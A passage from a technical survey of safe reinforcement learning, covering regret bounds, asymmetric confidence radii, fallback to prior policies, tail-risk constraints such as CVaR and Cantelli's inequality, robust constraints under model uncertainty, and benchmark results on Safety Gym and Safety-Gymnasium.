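Earlier analysis of S-OPS gave regret proportional to $1/m^2$ for small margins, and Zuo and Stradi prove $1/m$. They then observe that the agent need not keep the safe policy it starts with. Their own method, MA-OPS, first looks for a policy with a much larger margin, staying within the limit as it searches, and explores from there. If $M$ is the largest margin that any policy can have, the regret grows as

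$$\frac{\sqrt K}{M}+\frac{1}{mM}.$$

With $m=0.1$, $M=1$ and a million episodes, this is about 1010, while $\sqrt K/m$ is 10,000. Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm that meets the limit in every episode can improve on this bound by more than logarithmic factors. Their setting is hard because rewards may change arbitrarily between episodes, although costs and transitions follow fixed probabilities. The second term is the unavoidable loss from starting with a small margin, but the agent incurs it only once.

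A margin also matters if only the final policy has to be safe. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu and Li, 2026) bounds the number of episodes needed to learn a nearly optimal policy. If a small violation is acceptable, the bound is $SAT^3/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. If no violation is acceptable, it is $SAT^5/(\varepsilon^2M^2)$. For $T = 30$ steps and a margin of $M = 3$, the second bound is 100 times as large as the first.

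### Why reward needs the wider interval

In OptPess-LP, $\alpha_r$ equals $\alpha_c(1+4T/m)$, so the agent raises its reward estimates by far more than it raises its cost estimates. With 30 steps ($T$) and a margin of 3 ($m$), the factor is 41. This asymmetry comes from Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), who call "asymmetric radii" their main innovation in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*. They found that an agent with equal radii might not look for the best policy.

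Suppose rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1 and the cost limit is 0.5. A robot knows two routes well. A detour costs 0.3 and earns nothing, and a familiar route costs 0.5 and earns 0.8. A shortcut also costs 0.5 and earns 1, but the robot has rarely taken it. The robot's estimates of the shortcut's cost and reward each have a radius of 0.1, and by bad luck both are off by the full radius, at 0.6 for cost and 0.9 for reward.

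The shortcut's pessimistic cost is 0.7, above the limit of 0.5, so the robot can't take it every time. It can take the shortcut half the time and the detour otherwise, since $0.5\cdot0.7+0.5\cdot0.3=0.5$. With equal radii, the optimistic reward is 1.0 for the shortcut but only 0.5 for this mixture. The familiar route looks better at 0.8, so the robot stays on it, gathers no data about the shortcut and loses 0.2 in reward in every later episode.

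If the reward radius is eleven times the cost radius, the shortcut's optimistic reward is $0.9+1.1=2$, and the mixture's is 1. The robot now tries the mixture. As the robot collects data, the pessimistic cost falls and it may take the shortcut more often.

Pacchiano and colleagues' theorem gives a factor of $1+2/m$ when the cost radius has its ordinary size, which is exactly 11 for the detour's margin of $m=0.2$. With a margin of 0.02, the factor would be 101, because the robot could try the shortcut in only a small share of episodes and would need a larger incentive to do so. The wider radius also makes the agent spend longer on unfamiliar actions that turn out to be poor, which is why the regret depends on $1/m$. When Pacchiano and colleagues lowered the limit toward the cost of the safe action in a simulation with four actions, regret rose.

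*Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (2024) keeps two separate scaling factors in a version where each action, rather than the policy as a whole, has to pass the pessimistic cost test. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) obtains the factor $1+2B/m$, where $B$ bounds the size of the unknown parameters.

These methods raise reward estimates, whereas the pessimistic critics used in deep reinforcement learning lower them. Taking the smaller of two reward estimates protects the agent from chasing errors, but it also makes unfamiliar actions less attractive. In theory, an agent that already rules out anything that might break the safety limit should be more optimistic about reward than usual.

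### Falling back in the middle of an episode

The methods so far choose a policy before the episode begins. SOOPER, which Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, introduce, decides at every step. The agent starts with a cautious *prior policy*, which may come from a simulator or from recorded data. It tracks the cost of the episode so far and estimates the further cost of taking its preferred action and then following the prior policy. It takes that action only if

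$$\sum_{i<t}\gamma^i c_i+\gamma^t\,\bar Q_C(s_t,a_t)<d,$$

where $\bar Q_C$ is a pessimistic estimate. Otherwise it follows the prior policy. Ignoring the discount, suppose the robot has already incurred a cost of 14 and the limit is 25. If $\bar Q_C$ is 9 for driving between two hazards, the total is 23 and the robot may go. If it is 12, the total is 26 and the prior policy takes over.

Calculating $\bar Q_C$ exactly would require finding the worst of all plausible models, an idea that other methods build into the constraint itself. SOOPER uses an upper bound that is easier to compute. It trains several neural networks to predict what happens next and adds a multiple of their disagreement to the cost of each step.

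The agent improves its own policy inside this learned model, where crashes do no harm. A simulated episode ends as soon as the real robot would have had to fall back on the prior policy, and the agent receives a low estimate of what that policy would still have earned. It therefore learns to avoid falling back whenever it can earn more on its own. During this training, the agent also gets a bonus for visiting places where the networks disagree, although the same disagreement makes those places harder to enter. Since the simulated problem has no separate constraint, SOOPER needs no Lagrange multiplier.

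Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks. They trained the prior policy under altered physics, then let each method continue under the correct physics, with five runs per task. On all five tasks, SOOPER's average cost stayed within the limit throughout training, and its reward matched or beat that of every other method that stayed within the limit. Two of the three alternatives, CRPO and a method with a moving multiplier, started from the same prior policy but had no way to return to it. The third, SAILR, also hands control to a backup policy, which makes it a more informative comparison than the other two.

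SOOPER also met the limit when the agent saw only small grayscale images of a pole it had to swing upright. In another test, the prior policy came from two million recorded steps of Safety Gym's goal task. SOOPER improved on that policy without exceeding the limit and did better than the other methods.

The last test used a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tires. The prior policy came from a simulator, and the car then learned on the track, choosing actions 60 times a second. Over five runs, its reward roughly doubled and its average cost stayed within the limit throughout. This is good evidence that a fallback can work outside simulation, though the test covered only one short task and the car had a competent policy to fall back on.

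### What the proofs assume and neural networks lack

OptPess-LP, DOPE and DOPE+ count visits to each state, but a camera image practically never repeats. The three stacked images in SOOPER's test have 12,288 pixels in total, so every count would stay at 0 or 1 and every radius at its maximum. The linear program would also need variables for every possible image.

Kitamura and colleagues avoid counting by assuming that rewards, costs and transitions are linear in a fixed set of known features. Their method then meets the limit in every episode with regret of order $\sqrt K$, and its computing time doesn't depend on the number of states. It runs the safe policy only while its estimate of that policy's safety is too uncertain, and in their bandit version the number of such rounds grows only logarithmically. But a neural network learns its features during training, so an interval calculated for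 the old features is of little use for the new ones. Kitamura and colleagues say that theoretical results are scarce beyond small, countable problems.

SOOPER's own theorems allow continuous states, but they assume that the environment is smooth to a degree the agent knows, that its noise is normally distributed, and that the true dynamics lie within the model's stated uncertainty everywhere. The proof satisfies the last assumption by using a kernel model, a type of statistical model with known error bounds. The experiments instead estimate uncertainty from the disagreement among neural networks, which has no such bound. Wendl and colleagues found this estimate reliable in their tasks, but in Hou and colleagues' test of cost critics, disagreement poorly predicted the size of errors.

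The regret theorem's bound is $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt N$ for $N$ episodes, where $\Gamma$ measures how much there is to learn about the environment. This guarantees that the average regret shrinks to zero only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than the seventh root of $N$, which is plausible for very smooth dynamics but not for a world with many sudden contacts.

The assumption about the prior policy may be the hardest to meet. From every state, including those it would never reach by itself, the prior policy must have an expected cost no higher than that of the best policy within the limit. A policy that learned to drive slowly around hazards may be safe from the usual starting point but unable to avoid a crash if it takes over at full speed, two steps from a wall.

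## Should the constraint guard against bad luck and a wrong simulator?

A limit on expected cost permits occasional disasters, such as the gambler's cost of 120 in one episode out of six. It also gives no protection if the real world differs from the simulator in which the policy trained. Designers guard against bad luck by limiting the worst part of the cost distribution, and against a wrong simulator by requiring the limit to hold in every environment they consider plausible. Both precautions lower the average cost that a policy may have, sometimes so far that no useful policy meets the constraint.

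### Two robots with the same average

Suppose a steady robot has a cost of 15 in half of its episodes and 25 in the other half. An erratic robot has a cost of 10 in 98 percent of episodes and 510 in the remaining 2 percent, when it gets stuck in a hazard for about half the episode. Both average 20, so both meet a limit of 25 on expected cost. *TRC* (Kim and Oh, 2022) makes the same comparison with two normal distributions that differ only in variance.

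A *probability constraint* limits how often the total cost $C$ of an episode may exceed $d$:

$$\Pr(C>d)\le\varepsilon.$$

The erratic robot fails this test when $\varepsilon$ is 1 percent. It passes at 5 percent because the constraint treats a cost of 510 the same as a cost of 26.

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average cost over the worst share $\varepsilon$ of episodes, also measures how bad the bad episodes are. With $\varepsilon$ at 5 percent, the erratic robot's worst episodes are the 2 percent with a cost of 510 and another 3 percent with a cost of 10, so its CVaR is $(2\cdot510+3\cdot10)/5=210$. The steady robot's CVaR is 25. Any policy whose CVaR is at most $d$ also meets the probability constraint for the same $\varepsilon$, but the reverse doesn't hold.

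An ordinary CMDP can express the probability constraint if each episode has a cost of 1 when it exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise, but estimating a small probability accurately takes many episodes. If 2 percent of episodes exceed the limit, a batch of 100 contains two of them on average, and the typical error in the estimated rate is 70 percent of the rate. Estimating CVaR at 2 percent from the same batch also relies on just two episodes.

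### A margin that works for any distribution

Canary, the method in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, avoids estimating the tail directly. It uses the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, also called Cantelli's inequality, which needs only the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the cost. For any $x>0$,

$$\Pr(C\ge\mu+x)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+x^2}.$$

Setting $x=d-\mu$ and requiring the right-hand side to be at most $\varepsilon$ gives

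$$\mu+\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac1\varepsilon-1}\ \le\ d.$$

So the average cost can be at most $d$ minus a multiple of the standard deviation. At 5 percent that multiple is $\sqrt{19}\approx4.36$, whereas for normally distributed costs it would be 1.645. The table gives the highest permitted average for $d=25$ and a standard deviation of 3.

| Permitted chance of exceeding 25 | Any distribution | Normal distribution |
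|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16.0 | 21.2 |
| 5% | 11.9 | 20.1 |
| 2% | 4.0 | 18.8 |
| 1% | None | 18.0 |

At 5 percent, not knowing the shape of the distribution lowers the permitted average cost by 8.1. If each extra unit of cost brings 0.2 more reward, as on the short and long routes, this lowers reward by 1.6 points. At 1 percent, the average cost would have to be negative, so a robot that can't reduce the spread of its costs can't meet the constraint.

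The wide margin protects against lopsided cost distributions. A robot whose cost has a mean of 11.9 and a standard deviation of 3 might have a cost of 11.2 in 95 percent of episodes and reach the limit of 25 in the other 5 percent, which is exactly the permitted share. No bound that uses only the mean and standard deviation can therefore be tighter. If the designer assumed normally distributed costs and accepted a mean of 20.1, the cost could reach 25 in as many as 27 percent of episodes.

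A simpler precaution is to lower the limit from 25 to 20 for every policy. With normal costs and a standard deviation of 3, that would be just enough to keep the chance of exceeding 25 below 5 percent. But a fixed margin doesn't allow a robot a higher average cost when its costs become more predictable. Under Cantelli's inequality, a robot with a standard deviation of 1 may average 20.6, while one with a standard deviation of 5 may average only 3.2.

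### Training against the spread

Policy updates need a quantity that adds up step by step, as total cost does. Variance doesn't, but Canary can calculate it from the average of $C^2$, which becomes a sum over steps if each step contributes

$$c_t^2+2y_tc_t,$$

where $y_t$ is the cost so far in the episode. Three unsafe steps with a cost of 1 each contribute 1, 3 and 5, which add up to $3^2$. The twenty-fifth unsafe step contributes 49, so this term discourages a robot much more strongly from entering a hazard late in a bad episode than early in a good one. The robot has to know how much cost it has already incurred, so Canary adds $y_t$ to the state.

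Canary then makes trust-region updates like CPO's. It also has a similar worst-case bound, which is infinite in the experiments because they don't discount costs.

The mean and the variance draw on every episode with any cost, rather than only the worst 2 percent. In a test on a small grid, the relative error of the other two estimates grew as the permitted probability shrank, while the relative error of Canary's estimate stayed flat. This advantage shrinks when most episodes have no cost, which is what one would hope for from a well-trained robot among hazards.

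*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* compares Canary with a version of CPO that counts episodes over the limit and with a trust-region method that constrains CVaR. The main experiments allowed a 2 percent chance of exceeding the limit. A simulated ant had to run on a limited battery, a point robot had to reach goals among hazards, and an agent had to cross a small frozen lake while avoiding icy tiles. The table covers 30 runs per task and averages over the second half of training.

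| Task | Method | Chance of exceeding the limit | Runs within 2% | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Canary | 0.2% | 30 | 81 |
| Ant | CVaR | 3.8% | 0 | 123 |
| Ant | CPO | 3.0% | 0 | 203 |
| Point robot | Canary | 1.1% | 26 | 4.0 |
| Point robot | CVaR | 1.5% | 26 | 6.4 |
| Point robot | CPO | 6.0% | 0 | 12.1 |
| Frozen lake | Canary | 1.6% | 26 | 0.67 |
| Frozen lake | CVaR | 2.0% | 16 | 0.93 |
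| Frozen lake | CPO | 4.1% | 2 | 0.96 |

Canary had the lowest chance of a violation on every task, but also the lowest reward of these three methods. On the point robot's task, the CVaR method kept as many runs within 2 percent as Canary did and earned more reward. PPO without a constraint earned 1321 on the ant and 69 with the point robot, and Canary earned only about 6 percent as much on each task. The strict limit probably accounts for most of this loss, since CPO also earned less than a fifth of PPO's reward, even though it exceeded the limit. The averages cover only the second half of training, so they leave out earlier violations.

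The results also show that a normal distribution can badly underestimate how often costs exceed the limit. For the typical final policy on the ant, the average cost was 6.1 standard deviations below the limit. A normal distribution would put the chance of exceeding the limit at about one in a billion, but the measured rate was about two million times higher. For the point robot, the distance was 5.0 standard deviations and the measured rate was about 30,000 times the normal prediction. Cantelli's inequality gives an upper bound of 2.6 percent for the ant, about 13 times the measured rate, and 3.8 percent for the point robot, only 3 to 4 times the measured rate.

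Both bounds are above 2 percent, so these policies met the real probability constraint without satisfying the stricter one that Canary imposes. When no update satisfies this stricter constraint, Canary ignores reward, which may explain part of the lost reward. In a separate test on the frozen lake, violation rates settled between a quarter and half of the permitted rate. A designer who wants a violation rate of at most 2 percent could therefore try setting the limit to 5 percent and check the actual rate over many episodes.

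### Earlier ways to constrain the tail

Kim and Oh's method, TRC, also uses the mean and variance inside a trust region, but it assumes normal costs. CVaR then has a simple formula:

$$\text{CVaR}_\varepsilon=\mu+\frac{\phi(z_\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}\,\sigma,$$

where $\phi$ is the height of the standard normal curve and $z_\varepsilon$ the point that cuts off a share $\varepsilon$ of it. They used the worst 12.5 percent of episodes, for which the factor on $\sigma$ is 1.65. By coincidence, this is the same margin that a normal distribution requires for a 5 percent chance of exceeding the limit.

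On Safety Gym's goal task with three robots, TRC kept the CVaR between 16 and 19 per 1000 steps, below the limit of 25. CPO's was between 41 and 58. Kim and Oh calculated these values with the same formula, which assumes a normal distribution, so the values would not reflect an unusually heavy tail.

They then trained a wheeled robot in simulation and ran it in a real room with obstacles, without further training. In ten episodes per method, TRC never hit an obstacle, while CPO hit obstacles four times. WCSAC, an earlier method that also assumes normally distributed costs, had no collisions but earned a reward of −0.6, against 12.5 for TRC. Ten episodes without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

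*Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) already had a bound that holds for any distribution. The method constrains the cost of the worst single step in an episode, rather than the total cost, and requires the mean of that worst cost plus $k$ times its variance to stay within the limit. By Cantelli's inequality, the chance of exceeding the limit is then at most $1/(1+k^2\sigma^2)$. With $k=1$, this bound is 10 percent for a variance of 9 but 99 percent for a variance of 0.01, because the margin $k\sigma^2$ shrinks faster than the standard deviation as the variance falls. The designer therefore has to know the smallest variance that can occur before choosing $k$.

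It is also possible to be more cautious about reward than about cost. In *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2022) give more weight to the episodes in which the robot earned least, while keeping an ordinary limit on average cost. On Safety Gym tasks, their method earned more reward than standard training at the same permitted cost, which they attribute to better exploration and a continuing focus on the robot's weaknesses. But because the constraint limits only average cost, it would still accept the erratic robot.

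### Replacing an unsafe update on a humanoid robot

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a probability constraint for a humanoid robot and a small drone. Their method lets PPO propose an update and keeps it if it passes a safety test. Otherwise, it substitutes the nearest update that passes. If $\xi$ is the direction of the update, $g=J_C-d$ the excess cost and $b$ the gradient of cost, the test is

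$$b^\top\xi+\frac{\beta}{2}\|\xi\|^2\le-\alpha g.$$

The left side is the predicted rise in cost plus an allowance for error that grows with the size of the update. When the policy is within its limit, $g$ is negative and cost may rise by a fraction of the remaining margin. When the policy is over the limit, cost must fall by the same fraction of the excess. That fraction is 1.5 percent per update with the drone's settings and 0.001 percent with the humanoid's. C3PO requires a full return to the limit at once, so the recovery guaranteed by this method is much slower.

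Mestres and colleagues wanted at least 90 percent of the humanoid's episodes, and 95 percent of the drone's, to stay safe throughout. Training directly on this constraint tended to stall, probably because a single yes or no per episode carries so little information. They therefore limited the expected number of unsafe steps to 0.1 per episode for the humanoid. If the average is at most 0.1, no more than 10 percent of episodes can contain an unsafe step.

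This substitute can be far stricter than the original. Suppose the humanoid breaks its height limit for one second whenever it stumbles. At 50 actions a second, each stumble adds 50 unsafe steps. The substitute then allows stumbles in only 0.2 percent of episodes, instead of the original 10 percent.

But the experiments also discount cost by a factor of 0.99 per step, which works in the opposite direction. An episode lasts 500 steps, so an unsafe step at the end counts less than 1 percent as much as one at the start. With these settings, the paper's bound on the chance of an unsafe episode is about 3, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

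Mestres and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the violation during training stays below a bound that depends on the bias and noise of the estimates. A designer can lower the limit by that amount to meet the original limit. However, the bound includes the squared error of the cost gradient divided by $2\alpha$, and $\alpha$ is 0.00002 for the humanoid. A gradient error of 0.1 would therefore require a margin of at least 250, although the discounted cost can't exceed 100. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that they observed more safety than their guarantees imply and that the experiments don't meet all the assumptions.

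In simulation, over five runs per task, the humanoid learned to walk with far fewer violations than under plain PPO and eventually earned about as much reward. When it had to squat without lowering its hips below 0.4 meters, the method was safer than CPO and earned more reward, and it was safer than PPO with a moving multiplier at a similar reward. PPO with a well-chosen fixed penalty did about as well, but the right penalty depended heavily on the task. The policies worked on the real robots without further training, and the drone avoided approaching obstacles while staying inside its arena.

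Mestres and colleagues randomly varied the simulator, including floor friction, sensor errors and delays, to prepare for the real robots. A policy can meet a constraint on the average cost over such variations and still be dangerous under one of them. For example, a policy with a cost of 15 on nine kinds of floor and 100 on a tenth, slippery kind has an average cost of 23.5, which meets a limit of 25.

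### Requiring safety in every plausible environment

A *robust constraint* must hold for every transition model in a chosen set $\mathcal P$, where a transition model gives the probability of each next state after each action:

$$\max_{P\in\mathcal P}J_C(\pi,P)\le d.$$

*Fuz-RL* (2026) defines the set as all models within some distance of a nominal model, such as the standard simulator. Many methods let the worst model differ for each state and action. This lets them calculate the worst cost one step at a time, but it makes the estimate even more pessimistic. For example, the floor could be slippery wherever the robot needs to brake and sticky wherever it needs to turn, even though no real floor behaves like that.

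A designer still has to choose how to treat reward. Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, define two objectives subject to the same robust constraint. One maximizes reward in the nominal model, and the other maximizes the worst-case reward over $\mathcal P$. They recommend the first for tasks where changes in the environment affect safety much more than performance.

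Their agents act only in the standard simulator. At each step, the software also calculates where the same action would have led in a few altered simulators, for instance with a heavier pole or a longer leg. The reward critic learns from whichever of these next states is worst for reward, and the cost critic from whichever is worst for cost.

Mankowitz and colleagues tested the policies on six tasks, in altered simulators not used in training. They used two underlying learning algorithms, D4PG and DMPO, with five runs each. The table gives the average reward and the average amount by which cost exceeded its limit.

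| Worst case applies to | Reward, D4PG | Excess, D4PG | Reward, DMPO | Excess, DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 673 | 0.18 | 599 | 0.19 |
| Reward only | 708 | 0.17 | 686 | 0.19 |
| Cost only | 684 | 0.11 | 674 | 0.12 |
| Both | 734 | 0.10 | 752 | 0.10 |

This experiment isolates the effect of treating cost more cautiously than reward. Using worst-case cost produced nearly all of the improvement in safety, while using worst-case reward alone produced almost none. Adding worst-case reward to worst-case cost raised reward by 50 and 78 points, perhaps because the tests were run in altered environments. The reported spreads are about as large as these gains, so the improvement in reward is less certain than the improvement in safety.

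Even the best version didn't make the policies safe. Its average excess of 0.10 is about as large as the limits, which are between 0.1 and 0.115 on the tasks the paper describes in detail. On one walking task, by contrast, the robot's cost fell far below the limit, but the multiplier stayed positive because it depends on the estimated worst-case cost rather than the cost the robot incurs. Mankowitz and colleagues note that robust training may therefore be too conservative.

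They also tried a softer version with D4PG that averages reward over the altered simulators but keeps the worst case for cost. It earned 723 with an excess of 0.12. Overall, it did nearly as well as the fully robust version, but it tended to do worse when the simulators were changed a lot.

### When reward and cost have different worst cases

A slippery floor can make a robot crash but may also help it reach its goals faster, so the worst model for cost can be a good one for reward. A method that separately takes the worst case for cost and the worst case for reward evaluates a policy in two environments, although the robot will face only one. This is appropriate for the constraint, because the cost limit has to hold in every environment. But an ordinary Lagrange multiplier may not be able to handle the combined objective.

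Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, demonstrate this with a two-state problem. In an illustrative version, a robot earns a reward of 1 for each step at its workbench and must spend enough time at a cooling station. When it tries to leave the bench, it stays there with probability $p$ and otherwise reaches the station for one step. The designer knows only that $p$ lies between 0.25 and 0.75. The worst case for reward is 0.25, because most attempts to leave the bench succeed, while the worst case for cooling is 0.75, because most attempts fail.

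Let $q$ be the probability that the robot tries to leave at each step, and let the discount factor be 0.5. The worst-case totals are

$$\text{reward}=\frac{1}{0.5+0.1875\,q},\qquad\text{cooling}=\frac{0.125\,q}{0.5+0.0625\,q}.$$

If the constraint requires a cooling total of at least 0.1, the best policy has $q=0.42$. The table compares this policy with the two extremes. Each score is the reward plus a multiplier of 2.455 times the amount by which the cooling total exceeds 0.1. At this multiplier, the two extremes have equal scores.

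| $q$ | Worst-case reward | Worst-case cooling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 0 | 1.755 |
| 0.42 | 1.727 | 0.100 | 1.727 |
| 1 | 1.455 | 0.222 | 1.755 |

Never leaving the bench scores highest at a smaller multiplier, and always trying to leave scores highest at a larger one. The best policy that satisfies the constraint never scores highest. In the earlier choice between a short and a long route, every mixture of the routes scored the same at the right weight, but here the intermediate policy scores strictly lower than either extreme. A moving multiplier therefore tends to push training from one extreme to the other.

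With a single known $p$, the problem would disappear. Every step at the station would be a step away from the bench, so reward and cooling would always add up to 2 and trade off along a straight line. The tradeoff is no longer straight when reward and cooling are each judged by their own worst case. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) explains the general problem. Lagrangian methods rely on *strong duality*, which means the best achievable score at the right multiplier equals the best reward within the limit. The usual proof needs the set of achievable behaviors to be convex, and under worst-case models it may not be convex.

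Choosing between two policies at random before each episode would restore the higher value in this example. If the robot never leaves the bench in 55 percent of episodes and always tries to leave in the rest, the worst-case reward is 1.755 and the average worst-case cooling is 0.1. But this brings back the problem with averages, because in more than half of episodes the robot never cools down. Ma and colleagues note that another proof of strong duality also relies on a different set of policies. They use a cooling requirement of 1, which no policy can meet in this example, but the gap at a requirement of 0.1 supports the same conclusion.

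Their method, RRPO, does not use multipliers. It updates the policy to reduce the constraint violation when the worst case breaks the constraint by more than a tolerance, and to improve reward when the worst-case reward falls too far below the best so far. It keeps the best acceptable policy. On a small grid, CRPO, which switches between objectives without considering model error, learned a short path next to obstacles, while RRPO learned a longer path that stayed safe when the floor became slippery.

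RRPO's guarantee weakens as the set of models grows. Its bounds on lost reward and constraint violation both include a term proportional to the largest difference between any two models in the set, and longer training doesn't reduce that term. Ma and colleagues left the term out of an earlier version of the theorem and added it after a reviewer discussion.

A designer also can't simply find the worst simulator and train on that. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that for reward alone, when the worst model may differ by state and action, it doesn't matter whether the policy or the model is chosen first, but it doesn't show that any one model is worst for every policy. A simulator that is hard for a fast robot may be easy for a slow one, so the worst case has to change as the policy does.

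### How large should the set be?

A larger set protects against more surprises but leaves fewer acceptable policies. In the cooling example, suppose the true $p$ is 0.5, but the designer doesn't know this and allows for a range of values around it.

| Range of $p$ | Required $q$ | Actual reward | Actual cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | 0.21 | 1.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.42 | 1.81 | 0.19 |
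| 0.15 to 0.85 | 0.70 | 1.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.10 to 0.90 | None | None | None |

At first, the robot's caution reduces its reward somewhat. Once the upper end of the range passes 0.895, even a robot that always tries to leave can't guarantee enough cooling, so no policy satisfies the constraint. An ordinary multiplier would then rise without limit. A method that puts safety first would make the robot try to leave at every step and never return to pursuing reward, even though the real environment would be no more dangerous than before.

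Lowering the limit by a fixed margin avoids having to define a set of possible environments, but it doesn't account for how much each policy's cost rises when the simulator is wrong. Suppose a slow policy has a cost of 19 in the simulator and 22 on a slippery floor, while a fast one has costs of 15 and 40. Both policies meet the limit in the simulator even if it is lowered from 25 to 20. With a robust constraint that keeps the limit at 25 but also applies it to the slippery floor, only the slow policy is acceptable.

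*Fuz-RL* divides its uncertainty set into nested levels of increasing distance from the nominal model, which at least separates small errors from extreme ones. Confidence sets also shrink as an agent gathers data, but only when they cover facts that stay the same. An agent can learn how slippery the floor is today, but that data won't shrink a set that has to allow for worn tires or next winter's ice.

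## What do side-by-side experiments show about violations during training?

Four benchmarks from 2019 to 2026, each comparing many methods on the same tasks, suggest that methods that react faster to a violation get back under the cost limit sooner. Beyond that, the way a method is cautious about cost doesn't reliably predict how often it breaks the limit. The task and the software often matter more.

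### What a limit of 25 asks of a robot

OpenAI released Safety Gym to measure how well algorithms avoid harmful mistakes while they learn. It combines three robots (a point robot, a car with two driven wheels and a four-legged robot) with three tasks (reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box). Each combination has two levels with obstacles, the second more crowded, which makes 18 constrained environments. The obstacles include hazards on the ground, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes in every episode, so a robot can't memorize a safe route.

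Safety Gym leaves the cost limit to the user. Ray and colleagues chose 25, and the three later benchmarks kept it. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the suite on newer software and added robots, tasks and speed limits for simulated walkers, swimmers and runners. The same limit is much stricter on some of these tasks than on others. When the point robot had to reach goals, PPO trained on reward alone had a cost of about 48, so meeting the limit requires roughly halving contact with hazards. On the humanoid with a speed limit, PPO's cost was about 960, so meeting the limit requires a 97 percent cut.

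The speed tasks are still easier in one respect, because their cost signal is more frequent and less erratic. Ji and colleagues found that performance fluctuated much more on the navigation tasks.

### The surprise of 2019

Ray and colleagues trained CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian (the same moving multiplier combined with TRPO) three times on each of the 18 tasks and compared them with PPO trained on reward alone. CPO's final policies had 59 percent of PPO's excess over the limit, compared with 3 percent for PPO-Lagrangian and 2 percent for TRPO-Lagrangian. CPO's safety cost per step over the whole of training was also higher, at 65 percent of PPO's, compared with about a quarter for the other two.

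This contradicted the original CPO experiments, in which CPO kept closer to the limit than a moving multiplier did. Ray and colleagues blame the approximations in CPO's updates and infer that their tasks are harder than the earlier ones. They also left out the danger prediction that Achiam and colleagues had used to offset such errors. Ray and colleagues tuned all the methods by hand and warn that the results don't show each method's best performance.

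The safer methods also earned less reward than PPO. CPO earned 78 percent as much, TRPO-Lagrangian 33 percent and PPO-Lagrangian 24 percent. With the four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian earned essentially no reward. A robot that never learns to walk has few chances to enter a hazard, so part of the low safety cost may reflect failure at the task.

Ji and colleagues repeated the comparison in their own library. The final policy met the cost limit on 14 of 20 navigation tasks with PPO-Lagrangian, on 9 with the PID-controlled multiplier, and on 8 with CPO. TRPO-Lagrangian, which had the smallest violations in 2019, also met it on only 8. During training, CPO's cost swung less far above and below the limit than PPO-Lagrangian's, but it often settled above the limit.

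### Nine tasks and eleven rivals

Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO, which adds a correction when cost is over the limit, with eleven other methods on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They ran each method five times per task, for 10 million steps per run. The table gives average costs over the last 100 of 500 epochs for five of the methods. IPO and C-TRPO are the two barrier methods.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | PID | IPO | C-TRPO | CSPO |
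|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (speed limit) | 24.3 | 25.3 | 26.6 | 18.0 | 24.5 |
| Humanoid (speed limit) | 25.5 | 26.4 | 30.4 | 15.9 | 18.0 |
| Cheetah (speed limit) | 24.6 | 24.2 | 23.8 | 15.3 | 15.5 |
| Hopper (speed limit) | 22.6 | 21.4 | 27.1 | 23.2 | 7.1 |
| Swimmer (speed limit) | 30.5 | 24.7 | 25.6 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Car, press buttons | 25.8 | 32.7 | 34.7 | 34.8 | 23.4 |
| Car, reach goals | 26.8 | 24.6 | 27.1 | 28.3 | 24.0 |
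| Point robot, press buttons | 24.1 | 24.0 | 28.6 | 28.9 | 24.4 |
| Point robot, reach goals | 22.0 | 25.1 | 27.5 | 24.8 | 23.7 |

CSPO met the limit on all nine tasks. C-TRPO met it on all five tasks with speed limits but exceeded it on three of the four navigation tasks. This matches the results in the C-TRPO paper, where the barrier helped much more with speed limits than with hazards. IPO exceeded the limit on eight tasks, perhaps because an untrained robot may start over the limit, where IPO's barrier doesn't work.

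When the car had to press buttons, CPO's cost was 33.3, close to C-TRPO's. But no method learned much there. CSPO earned a reward of 0.70, CPO 0.85 and PID −1.36. In Ji and colleagues' tests of the same task, no constrained method earned more than 8 percent of PPO's reward. Safety-Gymnasium adds small rewards for approaching a target and, as *SB-TRPO* explains, the total can be negative if the robot moves away from it. The small differences in reward on this task are therefore weak evidence of which method is better.

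When the point robot had to reach goals, CSPO earned a reward of 23.79 at a cost of 23.7, and PPO-Lagrangian earned 21.78 at a cost of 22.0. Both met the cost limit, and their 95 percent intervals for reward overlap. On all four navigation tasks, CSPO earned the most reward of any method within the limit. On the cheetah task, it earned 2008, while FOCOPS, which works out an ideal constrained update and then fits the policy network to it, earned 2871 at a cost of 20.3.

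These averages are interquartile means, which leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. This makes reward comparisons less sensitive to a single odd run, but it can hide a dangerous one. If five runs had costs of 20, 22, 24, 26 and 100, the ordinary mean would be 38.4 and the interquartile mean would be 24.

### How long does a violation last?

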